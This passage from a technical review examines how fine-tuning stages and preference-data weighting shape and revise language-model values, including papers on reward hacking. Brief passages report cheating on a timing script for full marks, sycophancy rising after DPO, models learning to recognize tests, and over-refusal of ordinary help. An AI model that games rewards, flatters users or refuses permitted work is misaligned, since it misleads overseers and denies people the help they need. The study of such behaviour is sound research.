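The last two rows may be unreliable because the appendix lists exactly the same shifts for Llama and Qwen after SFT on Alpaca, for every topic and algorithm. Two different models would not produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error, and it isn't clear which model the numbers came from.

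DPO can change values that SFT has set. Bhatia and colleagues say DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already favors and only partly instills the ones it doesn't. That description fits the Qwen results but not the Llama results. On average, Llama moved slightly further toward opposition than toward support, and on abortion its probability of opposition rose by 90 percentage points.

The main text misprints one of the immigration results. It says that DPO with opposition-favoring labels shifted support by 0.46, but the appendix shows that support fell by 0.06 and opposition rose by 0.46. That rise is close to the 0.53 gain in support when the labels favored support, so the two directions were less unequal than the main text suggests.

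The paper's claim that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT also depends on the starting model. PPO hardly moved the models trained on WildChat, but it shifted the Alpaca model 36 points toward opposition, more than DPO did. That model moved much less toward support, perhaps because it was already supportive and had less room to change.

SimPO moved the WildChat models only toward support. Bhatia and colleagues attribute its limited effect to the margin, because a preference pair contributes little to training once the model satisfies the margin. Changing the margin's size made little difference. But SimPO's learning rate was also 20 times lower than DPO's, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference between their results comes from the algorithm.

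Training against an old answer doesn't always produce the new one. When the labels favored opposition to action on climate change, DPO cut the Qwen model's support by 37 points, but opposition rose by only 8 and neutral answers by 28. Similarly, preference pairs that penalize refusals might lead the anxiety assistant to give vague, noncommittal answers instead of practical help, so its developer should measure how often it gives practical help as well as how often it refuses.

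The results for racism look unreliable. The Llama model's support for racism apparently rose by 18 points after DPO with labels that favored opposing it. The judge may have scored answers as supportive because they took racism seriously, or the synthetic answers may have been unclear. A developer who relies on an automatic judge should read some of the answers behind any surprising score.

### How the SFT model acts as an anchor

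The KL penalty helps explain why values from SFT persist. If training reaches the optimal model, it multiplies the SFT model's odds of a new stance against an old one by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the new stance's reward minus the old one's and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the SFT model takes the new stance 1% of the time, so its odds are 1 to 99, and reviewers favor that stance 80 to 20. The reward lead is the logarithm of 4, or 1.39. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds by 4, and the new stance reaches only 4%. With $\beta=0.5$ the factor is 16, and with $\beta=0.1$ it is about a million. If the pairs have almost no value gap, reviewers might favor the new stance by only 52 to 48, and the results are very different:

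| Labels for the new stance | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | 4% | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 52 to 48 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

How often the SFT model already expresses a stance matters as much as the preference labels. Multiplying the odds of a stance by 4 raises its probability from 1% to about 4%, or from 50% to 80%. The same preference data can therefore seem to strengthen a view the SFT model already holds and do almost nothing for one it rarely expresses.

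The KL penalty doesn't fully explain the PPO results. Bhatia and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.05 for PPO and set $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO. If their reward model had learned even an 80-to-20 preference, a fully trained PPO model would have adopted the favored stance almost every time. The WildChat models must have stopped well short of that optimum, or the gap between the reward model's scores for the two stances must have been much smaller than the labels implied. The whole run would have taken fewer than 900 updates, given the dataset size and the paper's settings. PPO moved the models further when Bhatia and colleagues reduced the KL weight, so the penalty had some effect.

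Their advice on $\beta$ needs checking before anyone follows it. They say that a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference in PPO, as the formula implies, but lets it move further away in DPO. They report that a test of several values confirmed the DPO claim. But DPO is derived from the same objective as PPO, in which a larger $\beta$ penalizes distance from the reference more heavily.

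The two statements could both be true at different points in training. DPO starts with a model identical to its reference, and the first update's gradient is proportional to $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ could therefore move the model further in a short run, even if it would keep the model closer to the reference in a long one. This is only a possible explanation, and common optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients, which would cancel much of the effect. A developer who wants to move a model away from old values should test several settings of $\beta$ and measure the change directly.

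Another option is to change the anchor by using a different SFT checkpoint. Li, Wu and colleagues found in *Select Before Use* (2026) that the choice of checkpoint substantially affects the final model's performance, and that taking the one with the lowest validation loss often works badly. They studied overall performance, so their result doesn't show which checkpoint would make values easiest to change. The 38-point shift happened early, so a slightly earlier checkpoint may have much the same values.

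### Rewards for answers the model never gives

The formula describes the result of perfect training, but in practice reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model produces it. Suppose the SFT model gives practical help with anxiety in 1% of its answers, and the developer samples eight answers to each prompt. For about 92% of prompts, none of the eight will contain practical help. If the model gives such help in only one of every 10,000 answers, the share of prompts without a helpful answer rises to 99.9%.

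Many current methods score each answer against others to the same prompt. If every answer is a refusal with the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison. If the refusals differ in tone, the model learns to refuse more nicely.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows how rarity slows learning even when the new answer does appear. In this simple model, each possible answer $i$ has a score $\theta_i$ that determines its probability $\pi_i$. On average, training changes the score in proportion to

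$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. A rare answer gets a small update even if it is much better than the rest. With two answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, the odds of the better answer grow about 25 times more slowly when it starts at 1% than when it starts at 50%. At 0.01%, they grow about 2,500 times more slowly.

A head start can also matter when two answers earn the same reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that if two behaviors tie for the highest reward and others earn less, the more common one's lead over the other keeps growing. The proof assumes that the behaviors stay fixed and leaves out the KL penalty, which would hold the ratio between them at the SFT model's value. In that setting, training on a reward that doesn't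 depend on values can still strengthen whichever value SFT made more common.

Barzdukas and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning can sharply shift a model between behaviors it learned in SFT. They trained a small model to respond as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, while Bob did the reverse. After SFT, the model used each name about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to questions marked A, and the model responded as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions marked B. The researchers saw the same pattern in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

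In another version, they labeled the tasks by year, from 2024 to 2027. Training on tasks from 2025 improved performance on that year but not on 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. They designed the models to fail this way, so the experiment shows only that the failure is possible. It is still a useful warning for anyone who updates a model in rounds. The assistant might learn to help with anxiety in the kinds of prompts used in the latest round but keep refusing elsewhere.

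DPO avoids part of the sampling problem because the preferred answers can come from another source. In the wide-gap experiment, Qwen2.5-72B supplied answers that the trained model might never have produced, whereas PPO learned only from the model's own answers. This may partly explain why DPO moved the WildChat models further. It can't be the only reason, because PPO didn't make these models more supportive either, even though support was already common in at least one of them, according to the paper.

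Good habits from SFT may delay the effect of a bad reward without preventing it. In one of Geodesic's examples, a model can complete a task honestly and succeed 80% of the time, or cheat and always get full marks. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest method first, then switches to cheating with enough further training. The example has only a few possible behaviors, and Geodesic stresses that it doesn't prove that large models learn this way.

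### The Gemini comparison

Commercial models go through far more training than those in *Value Drifts*. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) tested whether the pattern holds for commercial models. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT on Gemini's own data mixture, then compared them with the production models, which had gone through every later stage.

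The tests covered a wide range of behavior:

- choices in dilemmas designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, and whether it noticed that it was being tested
- harmful answers to dangerous requests, and refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous
- cheating on a programming task by exploiting the script that timed the code
- behavior on 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's tool for developers

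The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly across these tests. This surprised the team, which concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior comes from pretraining and SFT together. The team now plans to intervene at the SFT stage. The result suggests that replacing old demonstrations may do more than adding new preferences afterward.

The team warns against applying the finding to other model families and says it may change in future versions of Gemini. It also expects many of the problems its automatic judge flagged in user prompts were false alarms. The error bars cover uncertainty in the tests but not variation between repeated training runs.

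Readers of the post also objected that the comparison doesn't include the pretrained models on their own, so it can't show how much SFT contributed. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may have been weak. If so, the result reflects Google's training more than the limits of the method.

Another reader asked what counted as SFT, which matters because the demonstrations may come from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) traced two of Gemini's unusual traits largely to the model that wrote the SFT answers, and found that filtering those answers often failed to remove such traits. So even when SFT sets a new model's values, those values can come from an earlier model's reinforcement learning.

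### When later training did change behavior

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can change values comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One received ordinary reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness, caution and openness to correction.

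The model with the extra data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When Jagadeesh and colleagues restricted the new data to health conversations, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. A small amount of data can therefore have a wide effect if the reward targets the right behavior.

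This fits the idea of a value gap, because the reward scored the traits directly. But the experiment didn't test whether preference training can reverse an opinion that SFT taught. Developers already want these traits, and OpenAI's newer models had been improving on them before this experiment. The study also doesn't compare the new data's effect with that of SFT on similar conversations.

OpenAI also tested whether the change would last by fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The model with beneficial training kept more of its good behavior, especially outside health. But Jagadeesh and colleagues compared it with a model that had gone through no reinforcement learning, so the benefit might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training on these particular traits.

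Reinforcement learning can also outweigh older influences even when it doesn't target values. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of synthetic stories about AI by Tice and colleagues. One copy was trained on stories of AI systems behaving well, another on stories of AI systems behaving badly, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

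On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the copies still differed in the expected order. On more realistic tests, the stories mattered less than the amount of reinforcement learning. In conversation tests, scores for good behavior rose during reinforcement learning on every measure except one about blackmail. The researchers call these results early and note that 340 million tokens may have been too few. They also suggest that the training may have made some models better at recognizing tests, in which case the scores would overstate how well those models behave.

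Preference training can also change values that nobody meant to change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the open model OLMo 3 7B across its training stages. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Much of the DPO data paired an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, as the Instella-MoE data did. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

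A larger model in the same family shows a similar change. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how much more often models agreed with a view when the user had stated it. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect rose from 19 to 42 points during DPO. These results complicate the account in *Value Drifts*, because the answers in a preference dataset can have little value gap on abortion or immigration and still differ consistently in another way, such as how readily they agree with the user. A developer who checks only the topics they had in mind could miss the change.

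Other traits seem stable. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a model of risky choices to OLMo 3 at each training stage and found no systematic change in attitudes to risk from either DPO or reinforcement learning. Some fitted parameters jumped between stages, particularly when the models had to work out the risks from examples, so the study is stronger evidence against a consistent trend than for no change at all.

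In all these comparisons, each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, which makes their effects hard to separate. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) deals with this by comparing five sequences of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In most cases, balanced data in the earlier stages leaves the model with no strong preference before the last stage begins. This design can isolate what each method does, but a developer with legacy data faces a harder case because its model already prefers the old answer.

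Reinforcement learning can also undo values that a developer wanted to keep. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes models that handle medication refill requests and can ask the patient questions first. SFT taught a careful procedure, which raised the score on high-risk cases from 0.151 to 0.195. It also led the model to ask too many questions in harmless cases, and the overall score fell from 0.386 to 0.318.

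Two versions of reinforcement learning then raised the overall score to 0.431 and 0.415, mostly because the model asked fewer questions. On high-risk cases, the scores fell to 0.032 and 0.043, well below the model's score before SFT. The overall score still rose because the average included enough harmless cases to outweigh this drop.

The anxiety assistant could fail in the same way. Training on new preferences might make it more helpful with everyday stress but less likely to do something the old demonstrations rightly taught, such as asking whether someone is in danger. Its average score could still improve clearly, so the developer should test crisis messages separately before and after preference training.

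## How much weight should old data keep?

As with old demonstrations, only some old preference labels still reflect what people want. If the developer of the anxiety assistant trains on every pair it has ever collected, the labels that favor refusals may outweigh the new ones. If it trains only on recent pairs, the assistant may lose behavior that people still want, such as asking whether someone is in danger. A simple compromise is to keep every pair but count the older ones less.

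### Discounting by age

Son and colleagues added age discounting to DPO. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), starts from a Bradley–Terry model in which rewards can change over time:

$$P(\text{1 beats 2 at time } t)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t)-r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

The developer wants the reward at the current time $T$, but every label comes from an earlier step. NS-DPO therefore fits only the current reward and gives each pair less weight the older it is:

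$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS-DPO}}=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_{w,i})-g(y_{l,i}))\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the step at which someone labeled pair $i$, and the rest is the ordinary DPO loss. A pair from the latest step has a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.95$ the weight halves about every 13.5 steps, and at $\gamma=0.9$ about every 6.6. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO. A step can be a day or a year, so how quickly a given $\gamma$ discounts old data depends on the unit the developer chooses.

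Son and colleagues also proved a limit on the method's regret, which is the average reward of the best possible model under today's preferences minus that of the trained model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is with high probability no more than

$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4}$$

where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward and $n$ is the number of pairs. $B_T$, the variation budget, caps the total change in the ideal model's parameters over the whole period. If that total stays the same, halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs. With preferences that never change, the usual rate is $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as many would do. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows along with the dataset, and a longer history doesn't shrink the bound at all.

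The proof sets $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, so faster drift means heavier discounting, but developers rarely know $B_T$. The proof also assumes a simple log-linear model, similar amounts of data at every step, and a reference model that covers all the relevant kinds of answers. It explains how drift and data trade off, but developers can't use it to calculate $\gamma$ for a real language model.

### An example with a late reversal

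Suppose a developer collects one preference pair per step for 100 steps, and every pair compares a refusal with practical help. The first 90 favor the refusal and the last ten favor help. The table shows the ten new pairs' share of the total weight. It also shows the effective number of pairs, which is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same precision. The effective number is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares.

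| Rule | Weight of the new view | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 10% | 100 |
| γ = 0.99 | 15% | 92 |
| γ = 0.95 | 40% | 39 |
| γ = 0.9 | 65% | 19 |
| γ = 0.8 | 89% | 9 |
| Last 20 steps only | 50% | 20 |
| Last 10 steps only | 100% | 10 |

The new view wins a majority only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.933. Preference optimization exaggerates a majority's lead, so a small change in $\gamma$ around this threshold can reverse the model's behavior. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the optimal model helps 2% of the time at $\gamma=0.95$ and 99.8% of the time at $\gamma=0.9$, even though both values look like mild discounting.

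Discounting also reduces precision. At $\gamma=0.9$ the 100 pairs carry the statistical weight of about 19, and the same loss applies to topics where nobody's view has changed.

The last two rows of the table are sliding windows, which give full weight to recent steps and none to the rest. A restart is similar, but it discards everything before a chosen step and then lets the data build up again. At step 100, a restart from step 91 and a ten-step window keep the same ten pairs. By step 110, the restart has 20 pairs, while the window still has ten.

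If the developer knows when the norm changed, as with a revision of the company's rules, a restart is the best choice in this example because it removes every contradictory label and no others. If the date is unknown, a developer who uses a window has to guess how long it should be. A window of 15 steps gives the new view 67% of the weight with 15 pairs, while $\gamma=0.9$ gives it nearly the same share with an effective 19 pairs. Son and colleagues cite earlier research that used both windows and restarts for decision problems that change over time, but they compared NS-DPO only with windows.

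### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments, so they knew exactly when and how preferences changed. The first test used an artificial problem with 20 pairs at each of 100 steps. Preferences stayed fixed until step 33, rotated gradually until step 66, and then stayed fixed again.

Ordinary DPO did worst at predicting preferences at step 101. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% correctly for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. A window of 33 steps, which fits the final stable period, reached similar accuracy but took longer to train. Longer windows included contradictory labels and did worse. A ten-step window eventually became about as accurate as the 33-step one but took even longer to train.

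The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three modified datasets:

| Source of the pairs | Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | A different reward model supplies the labels from step 51, 66 or 81 | NS-DPO stays above 50% accuracy, while DPO falls far behind when most labels flip late |
| GlobalOpinionQA, a survey dataset | Answers shift gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% for NS-DPO, about 55% for DPO |
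| HH-RLHF | Labels shift from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety | NS-DPO leads by over 10 points when the shift is gradual |

With sudden changes, the largest gaps were about 20 points and appeared when the change came late and affected most of the labels, as expected from the weights. After a change at step 81, the new labels are 20% of the data but have 65% of the weight at $\gamma=0.95$, the value used for UltraFeedback. On that dataset, NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally when 70% or fewer of the labels changed. They also performed about equally when nothing changed, from which Son and colleagues conclude that discounting is safe even if a developer isn't sure that preferences have drifted. But that test had 10,000 training pairs, and the precision lost to discounting could matter more for a topic with only a few dozen.

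The HH-RLHF results probably overstate how well the method works, because Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the true date of the change. Their formula gives every pair from before the change less than 1% of the newest pair's weight. A developer who knew that date could start over with only the newer pairs.

The experiments' accuracy metric is also narrow. Like the DPO loss, it measures change from the reference model, so a model can score well and still refuse nearly everyone. The experiments therefore show that discounting old data teaches a model which answer people now prefer, but not that the model will write such answers.

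Another remedy is to give the model the date as an extra input. In one comparison, Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt and trained with ordinary DPO on the survey data. Adding it made no meaningful difference, which may be partly because the test step was a number that did not appear in the training data. A separate output for each period might work better.

### What a label's age leaves out

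An old label can still be right. Suppose reviewers at step 20 agreed that the assistant should ask about immediate danger when someone describes a crisis, and nobody has labeled such a message since. At $\gamma=0.9$, each of those labels has about 1/4,600 of the newest label's weight. In practice, training stops long before such a weak signal has much effect, although in theory the model would learn the behavior with enough training if no other label disagreed. A developer can avoid this by setting $\gamma$ separately for each topic, or by weighting pairs by their effect on a new policy instead of their age.

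NS-DPO requires the date of each label, which many datasets don't record. Recorded dates can also be misleading. When an old reward model scores new answers, the scores have new dates but reflect old preferences, so the developer would need to find out when the judgments that trained the reward model were made.

Discounting also assumes that the latest labels are the most trustworthy. In the example, ten mistaken labels from one careless reviewer would receive the same 65% of the weight as a real change of norm. Son and colleagues acknowledge this choice. Using terms from Carroll and colleagues' comparison of objectives, they call their method partly a "privileged reward", because it treats present preferences as the correct ones, and partly an "initial reward", because future users will meet a model trained on preferences from their past.

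Finally, the weights apply only to the preference labels. The reference model keeps its old behavior whatever $\gamma$ is, and the KL penalty can keep the trained model refusing even if the developer deletes every old label. In their language model experiments, Son and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers in the dataset without adjusting for age, so it learned to imitate answers chosen under the old preferences at full weight before the discounting began. A developer who discounts old pairs should apply the same weights to the demonstrations used to train the reference model.

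### Training on demonstrations and preferences together

Legacy data often consists of demonstrations, while the newer data consists of preferences. In that case the developer can set the balance between the two sources directly by training on both at once. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, introduced a method of this kind called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It fits one reward model to both sources by repeating two steps:

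1. Train the language model to earn a high reward, with a KL penalty as usual.
2. Update the reward model so that each demonstration scores higher than an answer the language model has just written, and each preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by an overlapping team, give each source its own weight. The second step then minimizes

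$$-\,w_D\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_D)-r(x,y_M))\big]-w_P\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]$$

where $y_D$ is a demonstration, $y_M$ is the model's own answer to the same prompt, and $w_D$ and $w_P$ are the weights. Setting $w_D$ to zero gives the ordinary method of learning rewards from preferences alone. A simpler variant has no reward model and just adds the SFT loss to the DPO loss.

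The first term is based on the assumption that a demonstration is always better than what the model writes. Zeng and colleagues consider this reasonable if the demonstrations are high quality. But when the demonstrations are outdated refusals, the first term does the opposite of what the developer wants: each time the model writes a helpful answer about anxiety, it lowers that answer's score and raises the refusal's.

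Li, Zeng and colleagues worked out how the balance falls in a simple case with no prior leaning toward any answer. If there are only two answers and both sources have equal weight per example, AIHF adds up the counts:

$$P(A)=\frac{\text{demonstrations of A}+\text{comparisons that A wins}}{\text{all demonstrations}+\text{all comparisons}}$$

Standard training, which runs SFT first and then trains on preferences, instead multiplies the odds from the two sources. In one of the paper's examples, two answers are equally good, and 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, but ten comparisons happen to split six to four. Standard training gives the first answer a probability of 60%, because the evenly split demonstrations don't offset the noise in the comparisons. AIHF gives it 56/110, or 51%, which is much closer to the true value of 50%.

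The same averaging is harmful when the sources conflict. Suppose 900 of 1,000 old demonstrations are refusals to discuss anxiety, and 90 of 100 new comparisons favor practical help. With $\beta=1$, standard training multiplies the demonstrations' 1-to-9 odds of helping by the comparisons' 9-to-1 odds, so the model helps half the time. AIHF adds the 100 helpful demonstrations to the 90 comparisons that favor help and divides by the total of 1,100, so the model helps only 17% of the time. With ten times as many demonstrations in the same proportion, the AIHF figure falls to 11%, while the standard training figure stays at 50%.

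Li, Zeng and colleagues consider it reasonable for a large set of demonstrations to outweigh a few comparisons. That is true when both sources are noisy evidence of one norm, but after a change of norm it lets the size of the archive decide. The developer can correct for this by lowering the weight of each demonstration:

| Weight of a demonstration relative to a comparison | How often the model helps |
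|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 83% |
| 0 | 90% |

Choosing how to weight the old demonstrations against the new preferences means deciding which norm the model should follow where they conflict. The data can't determine the weights, because fitting one source more closely means fitting the other less closely.

Joint training worked well in experiments where the demonstrations and preferences agreed. Li, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. Answers from AIHF, their joint training method, averaged 1.17 on a separate reward model, compared with 0.71 for standard reinforcement learning and 0.46 for DPO. With 10,000 pairs, AIHF scored 1.19 and standard reinforcement learning 0.90, so the demonstrations helped more when there were fewer preference pairs.

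The gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 pairs. Its average across six public benchmarks was 64.8% with AIHF and 63.2% with DPO. With the simpler variant, SFT loss plus DPO loss, reducing the demonstrations' weight from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average from 63.5% to 64.3%. These differences are small. The two losses also have different natural scales, so a weight of 0.0001 doesn't mean that the demonstrations had almost no effect.

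None of this tests a conflict between old and new norms. The HH-RLHF demonstrations were preferred answers from the same dataset as the preference pairs, so they expressed the same judgments. The six benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning.

### Old refusals as examples of what to avoid

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, extend joint training to more kinds of feedback. Their method, LEOPARD, converts everything into rankings. A preference pair ranks one behavior above another. A positive demonstration ranks above everything the learner does, and a negative demonstration, an example of failure, ranks below it. For each behavior $\tau$, the method models a choice between it and everything ranked lower:

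$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau)}+\sum_{\tau'\text{ ranked below }\tau}e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

$R$ is the learned reward, and $\beta$ here measures how reliable a source is, so a developer could give old annotators a lower $\beta$. The loss is the sum of $-\log P(\tau)$ over all rankings, plus a smoothing term. Sources with more rankings therefore count for more, as in AIHF.

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot walk. When given positive demonstrations and preferences, it beat two other methods on all four tasks. One of those methods was the common practice of learning from demonstrations first and preferences second. The researchers attribute the result partly to LEOPARD's use of all the data throughout training. A model trained in the usual sequence can forget what only the demonstrations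 contained.

No mixture of feedback was best on all four tasks. Positive demonstrations alone gave the best results on two tasks, demonstrations with preferences on the third, and a mixture of all feedback types on the fourth. A program generated all the feedback from one true reward, so the sources never conflicted. The researchers did not test the method on language models.

The paper shows mathematically that if the total loss falls below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the learned reward agrees with every ranking in the data. The loss can't fall that low when rankings contradict each other, because any reward must get at least one of them wrong. A high loss doesn't prove a conflict, since noise and poor training also raise it. But if the loss is low for each source alone and high for the two combined, the developer has reason to look for a conflict.

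After the norm on anxiety changes, the developer could also keep the old refusals as negative demonstrations, or examples of what to avoid. But LEOPARD would then rank a refusal below everything the model writes, including reckless advice. Brown and colleagues had a similar problem in a cliff-walking task, where the learner's own attempts could be as bad as the negative demonstrations, so for that task they ranked negative demonstrations below only the positive ones. Ranking a refusal below only a specific helpful answer would be safer for the assistant too.

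### When a model should forget

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without it forgetting what it learned earlier. Several methods apply it to preferences, and they differ in how they select what the model should retain.

*Beyond Static Models* describes Continual PPO (CPPO), which changes the weights of examples during reinforcement learning to balance improvement against stability. The evidence for it is narrow, because *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that CPPO's developers used a single dataset of Reddit summaries split into two parts.

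*COPR* (2024) describes a method that calculates a target for each round of preferences by raising the previous model's probabilities for highly ranked answers. It trains the model toward the newest target, with the constraint that on a stored sample of old prompts, the model must stay at least as close to each earlier target as it was when the round began. If the model drifts further away, a multiplier increases the penalty for drifting until it moves back. In tests on assistant conversations, Reddit summaries and film reviews, the method did better than other continual learning methods when reward models, GPT-4 and people judged the answers.

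Those tasks can coexist, because a model can write good summaries without getting worse at film reviews. Reversing an earlier preference is different. COPR assigns rewards by rank alone, so with two answers the better one always gets 0.5 and the worse one −0.5. If the first round favors refusals, its target multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{1/\beta}$, and the target of a second round that favors help divides them by the same number. At best, the second target returns the model to where it was before the first round. An added loss for imitating the top-ranked answer pushes the model further toward help, but the constraint pulls it back toward refusing. The paper counts such a contradiction between new preferences and old targets as forgetting.

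LifeAlign stores a random 20% of each round's pairs and mixes them into the next round. It also changes the DPO loss to

$$-(1-p)^2\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model's implicit rewards assign to the labeled preference. The extra factor is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.81 when $p$ is 0.1, so training concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong. For norms that still hold, this protects old lessons efficiently, because a stored pair matters only once the model starts to forget it.

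After a reversal, the same feature works against the new norm. As the model learns to help, it starts getting the stored refusal pairs wrong, so their factor rises while the factor for the new pairs falls. Suppose two rounds of equal size compare the same two answers, the second reverses the first, and there are then five new pairs for each stored one. Ordinary DPO would settle on an 83% preference for help, matching the data, while LifeAlign's loss would settle on about 65%.

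LifeAlign then shrinks the part of the new weight change that lies along directions in which earlier rounds moved the weights, multiplying it by a chosen factor below 1. This procedure doesn't distinguish between accidental damage to an old lesson and a deliberate reversal of it. If the first round moved the weights one unit toward refusing, undoing that takes one unit in the opposite direction. With a factor of 0.2, the model would move back only a fifth of the way.

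Li, Zhou and colleagues report better alignment and retention than earlier continual learning methods on a sequence of six datasets. The datasets cover helpfulness, instruction following, harmlessness and truthfulness, all of which a developer would normally want to keep. *Beyond Static Models* notes that continual alignment still has no dedicated benchmark in which norms conflict.

Retention methods can prevent much of a model's forgetting when nothing has been withdrawn, according to the survey's own comparison, which used ordinary tasks instead of preferences. A model fine-tuned on one task after another lost an average of 40 points from its best scores on earlier tasks. With O-LoRA, which confines each task's updates to separate directions in the weights, the average loss was 9 points.

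The standard measures would nevertheless reward the wrong model after a norm changes. Suppose a developer tests two versions of the anxiety assistant on old labels, which favor refusals, and new labels, which favor help. One version has changed completely and scores 5% on the old labels and 95% on the new ones. The other has not changed and scores 95% on the old labels and 5% on the new ones. Both average 50%, but the forgetting rate, which measures the drop from a model's best earlier score, is 90 points for the first and zero for the second, so the unchanged model looks better.

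Developers should therefore try to prevent forgetting only for norms that are still in force, because an update that withdraws a norm is meant to make the model forget it. COPR has a separate multiplier for each earlier task, so a developer could drop one constraint and keep the others, but only if each task corresponds to a norm. If a task is all the data collected in one year, the refusals and the crisis instructions share a constraint, and the developer can't drop it for one and keep it for the other. The developer of the anxiety assistant should remove the refusals from the stored sample, keep the crisis examples, and measure retention only on what it still wants the model to do.

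## What can a developer do when its own rules change?

A developer that rewrites its own rules has the new norm in writing, whereas after a shift in public opinion it has to infer the norm from new labels. It can therefore check each old label against the new rules and keep every one that still agrees, instead of discounting labels by age.

### Sorting old pairs under a new policy

TRACE, the method from Sen Sharma and colleagues, needs the old preference pairs, the model they trained and the text of the new policy. A judge model, GPT-4o in the experiments, reads both answers in each pair and decides whether each one complies with the new policy. The two verdicts determine what happens to the pair:

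| Group | Old winner | Old loser | What TRACE does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | Violates | Complies | Swaps the preference |
| Punish | Violates | Violates | Makes both answers less likely |
| Retain | Complies | Either | Keeps the model's behavior |

In one of the test policies, the old rules banned insults, specific medical advice and help with financial crime. The new rules call for blunt criticism when a user wants a critique, also ban any discussion of alternative medicine, and leave financial crime unchanged. Here is an invented pair for each group:

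- **Invert:** A user wants a harsh review of a business plan. The old winner is gentle praise, and the old loser is a blunt list of flaws.
- **Punish:** A user asks about homeopathy for an ear infection. The old winner describes the usual remedies in general terms and suggests a doctor. The old loser names a remedy and a dose.
- **Retain:** A user asks how to run a fake charity. The old winner refuses, and the old loser gives instructions.

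The homeopathy pair shows why a developer can't simply swap the winner and loser in every pair whose winner breaks the new rules. The old label recorded only that the loser was worse under the old policy, and an answer can be worse in many ways. For the anxiety assistant, a refusal may have beaten a breathing exercise in one pair and beaten advice to stop taking medication in another. Swapping the second pair would train the model to give that dangerous advice. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this mistake the false dichotomy problem.

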